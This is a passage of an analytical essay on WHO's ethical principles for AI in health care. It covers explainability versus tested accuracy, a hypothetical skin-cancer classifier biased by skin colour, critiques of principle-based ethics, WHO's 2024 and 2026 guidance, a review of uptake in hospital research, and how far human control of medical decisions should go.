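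Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and a member of the expert group, argued the contrary in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Medicine often relies on treatments that work for reasons nobody yet understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it did. If an opaque system detects more cancers than one that doctors can explain, insisting on an explanation means missing cancers that the opaque system would have detected.

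WHO cited the article and largely adopted its reasoning in two later chapters. It rejected the view that transparency should always take priority over accuracy, saying this may be neither possible nor desirable in medicine. Understanding how a system reaches its judgements may be valuable, WHO wrote in ITU's edition, but should not replace evidence from prospective trials, which test the system on new patients. It recommended that regulators require randomised trials, not just comparisons with existing datasets. It also warned that explanations can mislead. A model may detect a correlation that isn't causal, and a doctor who mistakes it for a cause may use the system in untested ways.

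Explanations can nevertheless reveal errors that a trial would miss. WHO mentioned that an algorithm for predicting death might learn that patients who see a chaplain are at greater risk. The algorithm could do well in a trial at the same hospital, because dying patients there do see the chaplain more often. It would fail in a hospital where the chaplain visits everyone, and an engineer who could see which inputs mattered would know this in advance. WHO also said that developers should test a system where people will use it, which would catch the error, but only after another trial. Trials are slow and expensive, as WHO acknowledged, and their results may not hold for software that keeps changing.

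The guidance is therefore closer to London's position than its third principle suggests. It keeps explainability as a goal but treats tested performance as the stronger requirement, which seems right for medicine. This is also compatible with much of Floridi and Cowls's principle, because a hospital can answer for a system's mistakes, and disclose its training data and test results, without being able to explain any single output.

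### A skin-cancer classifier

ITU's edition describes a highly accurate system for detecting skin cancer, trained on data from fair-skinned people in Australia, Europe and the United States. Suppose a hospital buys a similar system that detects 95 of every 100 cancers on light skin but only 70 on dark skin. The hospital's dermatologists detect 85 of every 100 on either.

Using the system for everyone would already be wrong under the four principles. Among dark-skinned patients, it would miss 15 more cancers in every 100 than the dermatologists do. This would violate nonmaleficence, and also justice, because the burden would fall on one group. Respect for autonomy requires the hospital to warn patients of the difference. Beneficence is a reason not to simply discard the system, because it would find 10 more cancers in every 100 among light-skinned patients.

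But the hospital can act on these duties only if it knows how accurate the software is for each group, and the brochure may give a single overall figure. The six principles add duties for people who never meet the patients. The developer should publish the accuracy for each group and the source of the training images, and should collect extra images of dark skin. Dark-skinned patients and their doctors should take part in the design. After the purchase, the hospital and the developer should keep measuring the results, compensate patients who are harmed and withdraw the system if it fails. Dermatologists can also make better use of their power to override the software, because they can see from the published results when to distrust it.

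The six principles do not settle whether the hospital should use the software for light-skinned patients and dermatologists for everyone else. Nobody would be worse off than before, but the hospital would detect ten more cancers in every 100 among light-skinned patients than among dark-skinned patients, when both groups had previously received equally good care. WHO wrote that developers have a duty to avoid "introducing or exacerbating health-care disparities", which counts against this plan. Withholding the software from everyone would keep care equal, but some cancers would go undetected and dark-skinned patients would not benefit directly. It might put pressure on the developer to fix the product, and WHO blamed such failures partly on haste to reach the market.

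The best of these options is probably to use both methods for a limited period while the developer pays for better data. But WHO warns in its guidance that collecting more data from excluded communities risks "data colonialism", or taking data from people who have little legal protection and may gain little in return.

### The objection that principles do not decide cases

Critics of bioethics made a general version of this complaint in the early 1990s. Clouser and Gert, whom Heuser and colleagues quote, wrote that the four principles are "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters for consideration". A hospital that labels its dilemma "beneficence against justice" is no closer to resolving it. Clouser and Gert thought that only a complete ethical theory could supply the missing procedure. John Arras concluded instead that people reason from familiar cases, not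 from theories. On that view, the hospital might do better to study how well doctors have managed with the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures blood oxygen less accurately on dark skin.

In 2019 Brent Mittelstadt, then at the University of Oxford, raised a different objection, arguing that principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks. As Heuser and colleagues summarise the argument, doctors share an aim, owe special duties to their patients and inherit a long professional tradition. They also have licensing schemes, ethics committees and other ways of turning principles into practice, and clearer legal and professional accountability. A doctor who betrays a patient's confidence may lose the right to practise, whereas a programmer who does something comparable may lose a job but has no licence that can be revoked.

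This is a serious problem for WHO's claim that programmers should take on clinicians' duties, because writing down a duty does not create a body to enforce it. The problem is less serious for AI in health than for AI in general, since companies that sell diagnostic software often need a regulator's approval and hospitals can demand evidence before they buy. It is most serious for wellness apps and other products sold directly to the public, which may face neither check.

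Heuser and colleagues add that it is often unclear whom AI principles address. A doctor, a hospital and a health ministry can each do different things about a biased system, and a principle addressed to all of them may lead none of them to act. WHO's guidance is open to this criticism because it often doesn't specify who should act. Heuser and colleagues still want to keep principles, but they argue that applying them takes judgement about the practices through which people live, such as caring for a parent or dying at home, which no list can fully capture.

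WHO wrote that technology companies' ethical guidelines may amount to "ethics washing", because the public has little say in them, the companies check their own compliance and nobody can enforce them in court. WHO's principles do better on participation and on redress for past harm, but a patient cannot enforce them in court either.

WHO proposed resolving conflicts between principles through a fair decision-making process. For the skin-cancer system, this could mean a committee of dermatologists, managers and patients with different skin colours that publishes its reasons and hears appeals. The committee would be more likely than a purchasing manager to notice who bears the risk. But WHO did not say who should choose the members or what should happen if they disagree. A process that most patients consider fair could also still neglect a minority. WHO's call for governments to ban or restrict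 uses that violate human rights limits what a committee may decide.

Goodman and colleagues conceded that principles alone are not guidance, but wrote that they should "inform debate surrounding practical questions and challenges". They called for specific tools to help programmers build ethics into their designs and governments write it into their laws. That is a reasonable reply to Clouser and Gert, since WHO never offered the six principles as a decision procedure. It only partly answers Mittelstadt, because it takes a regulator, a court or a paying customer to make a company use such tools.

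## How the principles have been used and tested, 2021 to 2026

### Early criticism

A month after the guidance came out, Privacy International, one of the organisations that had reviewed it, published a mostly favourable assessment, *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*. The group, which campaigns on privacy and surveillance, approved of WHO's use of human rights law and its frankness about biased data, unequal access and the power of technology companies.

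Privacy International's main complaint was that WHO warned against "techno-optimism" but did not question the assumption that AI would make health care more efficient. Privacy International saw little evidence for this. The complaint also applies to the six principles. They cover how to use AI well, but a health ministry also needs to ask whether the same money would do more good if spent on nurses or vaccines. The sixth principle comes closest to addressing that question, because it says health systems should not introduce AI that they cannot sustain.

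Two examples in WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) support the complaint. Many health systems adopted a model for predicting sepsis from a large American supplier of electronic health records. Independent researchers later found that the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, although it sent alerts for nearly one in five hospitalised patients. The company disputed this, and later released a new version. The other example is a randomised trial of a different system, which predicted sepsis three hours earlier, but just as many patients died and hospital stays were just as long.

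Privacy International also wanted a human rights impact assessment for every use of AI in health care, and regulators prepared to ban some uses. WHO had already recommended both impact assessments and bans, so the two disagreed more about whether AI deserved the benefit of the doubt than about remedies. Privacy International went further than the six principles on public contracts, warning that governments often let a company build, run and maintain a system, and then can't modify it or change supplier. A hospital in that position would struggle to follow WHO's advice to stop using a technology that does not work.

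### Large multimodal models

In 2024 WHO published *Guidance on large multi-modal models*, which it reissued in 2025. These models, including those behind ChatGPT, can accept text, images and other data and perform many tasks. WHO wrote that in 2021 it had seen no evidence that they would be widely available so soon. The expert group had the same co-chairs and lead writer as for the 2021 guidance, and it kept all six principles as the basis of its advice.

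The 2024 guidance partly addressed Privacy International's complaint. WHO listed overestimating the benefits of these models as a risk to health systems. It also wrote that nobody should assume the models are safe, effective or better than existing methods, including those that do not use AI, and that developers and the companies that adapt their models should have to prove it.

WHO's biggest change was to state much more clearly who should do what. Suppose a technology company trains a general model, a smaller firm turns it into an app that advises people about their symptoms, and a hospital offers the app to its patients. The technology company is responsible for problems such as biased training data, because nobody further along can correct them. The smaller firm must also meet regulatory requirements, and its obligations grow if it substantially changes the model. The hospital should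 avoid using the app in unsuitable settings and should warn patients about known errors. This answers much of the objection that it is unclear whom AI principles address.

WHO also made its idea of collective responsibility more practical. Governments could presume that a model caused a patient's injury, so the patient would not have to prove it. They could also make companies strictly liable, so the patient would not have to show negligence. WHO acknowledged that strict liability might discourage the use of more sophisticated models, and suggested no-fault compensation funds as another option. All three measures aim to compensate patients rather than punish staff, so they avoid the main objection to collective responsibility.

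WHO shortened its summary of the sixth principle to one sentence, which covers sustainability but not responsiveness. However, it expanded its discussion of the environment, citing estimates that one company used 3.4 gigawatt-hours of energy to train a model, about as much as 300 American households use in a year, and that a chatbot needs half a litre of water to answer 20 to 50 questions. Both figures are for early models and may not reflect current ones. WHO recommended that governments require developers to address their carbon and water footprints, but again set no target.

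WHO later wrote that "human rights and ethical principles are non-negotiable", whatever the risk or benefit of a technology. It was arguing against regulators who might exempt supposedly low-risk systems from scrutiny. The statement makes sense for human rights, which set a minimum, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2021 guidance, in which WHO said that its principles often need weighing against each other. For example, a company might make a medical chatbot safer by keeping patients' conversations to train it. The second principle favours keeping them, but the first favours deleting them if the patients have not agreed, so the company can't treat both as non-negotiable. WHO may have meant only that nobody should ignore a principle altogether.

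In its 2024 summary of the first principle, WHO wrote that humans should remain "in control" of medical decisions, dropping the word "full". This may only have been for brevity. The passage on consent is more significant. In 2021 WHO said that patients who refuse AI must not lose essential services. In 2024 it predicted that once AI is part of routine care, patients "may be unable to withhold consent", especially if no alternative is easily available. WHO did not withdraw the earlier rule, but it seems to have doubted that hospitals could follow it.

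### Ethics review of research

On 21 September 2026, WHO (2026) announced its report on AI in health research. The report is mainly for researchers and research ethics committees, which normally review studies on people before they begin. The co-chairs and lead writer were again the same.

Five years after publishing the six principles, WHO reported that they "are not yet applied to ethics review of AI-related health research". The reasons have more to do with the ethics committees than with the principles. In many countries, researchers who use only anonymised data do not need a committee's approval. Companies might not submit their studies. Many committee members are volunteers with no training in AI, and they usually review a study before its most serious risks are apparent.

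WHO described a committee that considered a plan to detect depression from the voices of 25 adolescents who were already receiving psychiatric treatment. A company would analyse the recordings. The committee asked who would own the resulting tool, who could use the recordings and what would happen to them afterwards. WHO listed other questions the committee could have asked, including what evidence supported the hypothesis, how the researchers would make sure that such vulnerable patients gave informed consent, and whether a study of 25 people could show anything about adolescents in general.

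WHO organised its analysis around the usual requirements of research ethics, such as informed consent, scientific validity and fair selection of participants, rather than its own six principles. The two lists overlap a good deal, since informed consent protects autonomy and fair selection serves equity. They differ mainly on explainability, which WHO now said may be "neither relevant nor necessary" when a committee assesses a study. It pointed out that people can consent to a drug trial even if nobody fully understands how the drug works. Alex John London, still a member of the expert group, had made a similar argument in 2019.

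WHO still demanded transparency. It wanted researchers to tell committees about a model's training data, error rates and known biases, and to publish their trial results. In effect, it kept the part of the third principle that helps people check whether a system works, but gave up much of the part about understanding how it works. That seems reasonable for a committee, which has to decide whether a study is safe and worth doing.

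WHO announced "recommendations", but the report is more tentative, offering "considerations" that it calls a starting point. WHO expects that AI may become so ordinary in health research that it will no longer need separate guidance.

### The principles in hospital research

The best evidence on whether researchers took up the principles comes from Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They searched four databases and Google Scholar for English-language papers up to December 2023 about AI in hospitals, and included the 673 that discussed at least one of WHO's principles or an equivalent. Two reviewers searched each paper for keywords and judged whether it treated each principle in depth, mentioned it briefly or left it out. A paper treated a principle in depth if it argued about it at length, gave examples or built it into the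 study. The reviewers separately examined 44 papers on developing a particular clinical application.

| Principle | Treated in depth, all 673 papers | Treated in depth, 44 application papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomy | 42% | 27% |
| 2. Well-being and safety | 26% | 11% |
| 3. Transparency and explainability | 45% | 48% |
| 4. Responsibility and accountability | 29% | 7% |
| 5. Inclusiveness and equity | 49% | 36% |
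| 6. Responsive and sustainable AI | 6% | 0% |

About two thirds of the papers appeared after WHO published the guidance. Ihaddouchen and colleagues found that the earlier and later papers both covered an average of 2.0 principles in depth, and that the mix of principles hardly changed. This suggests that the guidance did not persuade researchers to consider a wider range of ethical questions.

This is fairly good evidence that the guidance did not broaden the academic discussion in its first two and a half years, but much weaker evidence about its overall influence. WHO wrote mainly for health ministries, which could have changed their rules without affecting these papers. Academic publishing is also slow, so researchers had probably started many of the papers from 2021 and 2022 before the guidance came out. A low average is not necessarily a failure either, because a careful paper about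 racial bias in one algorithm may be more useful than one that devotes a paragraph to each of the six principles.

The percentages can also mislead in the other direction. The reviewers left out papers that did not discuss ethics at all, so 42% is not the share of all research on hospital AI that deals with autonomy. A paper could also count as addressing a principle even if its writers had never heard of WHO's list. One example of in-depth treatment, a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that shows which measurements mattered over time, was published in 2016, five years before the guidance.

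Two of the review's nine authors helped make the guidance. Andreas Reis helped run the project at WHO, and Jeroen van den Hoven sat on the expert group. Bias towards finding the guidance influential is not a serious worry, because the main result points the other way. Their involvement may matter more for the review's conclusion that the field needs more practical guidance, which WHO might provide.

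The 44 application papers are the most worrying part of the review. They are the closest to producing something a hospital could use, yet only 11% treated well-being and safety in depth and only 7% treated accountability. None treated sustainability in depth, which was already rare in the general AI guidelines of the 2010s. Transparency and explainability, a principle that WHO was about to qualify, received the most attention. Nearly half of the papers dealt with it, perhaps because developers can build explainability into a model much more easily than compensation for injured patients.

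However, most of these applications were at an early stage. Ihaddouchen and colleagues graded them on a scale from 1, identifying a problem, to 9, full use in clinical care. None was above 6, the level at which developers test a model in real time without letting it affect treatment. Developers may think more about accountability once a hospital is ready to buy, but they make choices about training data much earlier, and those choices are expensive to reverse.

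The review covers little about poorer countries, since 83% of the papers had a first author in a high-income country and none had one in a low-income country. It also covers little of what governments have done. WHO reported in 2026 that only some countries had updated their national research guidelines for AI. India did so in 2023, with principles that include autonomy, safety, accountability and equity. Its list overlaps heavily with WHO's, but this does not show that India copied it.

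New Zealand set up a national group to review proposals for using AI in its public health system. The group checks each proposal from eight perspectives, including those of clinicians, consumers and the Indigenous Māori population. This is close to the fair decision-making process that WHO asked for in 2021, though the idea may have come from elsewhere.

### Should humans keep control of medical decisions?

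The first principle's demand for full human control has become harder to defend as AI has improved. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

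Suppose that the system and a physician each diagnose the same 100 very hard cases and perform at these rates. The system is wrong in 17 cases, so the physician can correct it at most 17 times. But in at least 47 other cases, the system is right and the physician is wrong. If the physician always insisted on their own diagnosis, many more patients would be harmed than helped. For the emergency cases, the physician could correct the system at most 20 times, and overruling it would be a mistake at least 33 times.

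Some real physicians would change their minds after seeing the system's answer and realising they had missed something. The most useful comparison is therefore between AI working alone and clinicians who can see its advice, which these figures do not provide. The cases were also simulated. Each published case had a known answer, whereas doctors see many patients whose symptoms are never clearly explained. Generalists would usually refer the hardest cases to a specialist. The sepsis trial also shows that more accurate predictions do not always lead to better health.

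There are still good reasons to keep a clinician involved. A clinician may know that a patient is frightened of surgery or cannot afford a treatment, and can be asked to justify a decision afterwards. Clinicians may also notice when a system goes wrong in ways its developers did not expect, although frequent alerts make this harder. WHO reported that the sepsis model's alerts led to fatigue among staff. Independent researchers, rather than staff, found how many patients the model missed.

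Human control can also be merely formal. In its 2024 guidance, WHO warned of automation bias, in which clinicians trust a system so much that they overlook mistakes they should have caught. A doctor who approves 200 recommendations a day without reading them is formally in control but does not protect patients. WHO also repeated its warning that reliance on AI can erode clinicians' skills. Such erosion would make a rule requiring clinicians' approval less protective over time, which is a reason to keep them in practice.

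Whether to use an algorithm can depend on more than its accuracy. New Zealand legalised assisted dying for people who meet certain criteria, including a terminal illness likely to end their life within six months. An algorithm to identify patients who met the time limit looked feasible and potentially accurate, but the national AI group raised concerns about who would see the prediction, how it might affect them and whether clinicians would come to rely on it without realising. A doctor's power to overrule the algorithm would not have helped a patient who had already seen an unwanted prediction of their own death.

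Renewing prescriptions is more suitable for delegation, and a pilot programme in Utah lets AI do it without a clinician. Someone has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and many renewals are routine. Patients may also be harmed if they run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. But a patient's kidneys may have deteriorated since the last prescription, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the first. WHO's 2024 guidance gives prescribing as an example of a higher-risk use, for which developers should have to provide stronger evidence.

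Utah's pilot can comply with the first principle only under the looser reading of full control, that people decide what to delegate and can take it back. That reading is better for narrow, repetitive tasks if trials with real patients show that AI alone does at least as well as clinicians who use it. For decisions such as whether to operate, patients should be able to discuss the choice with a clinician and refuse what the AI recommends. A health system that delegates a task also needs to keep enough people practiced at it to take over if the software fails.
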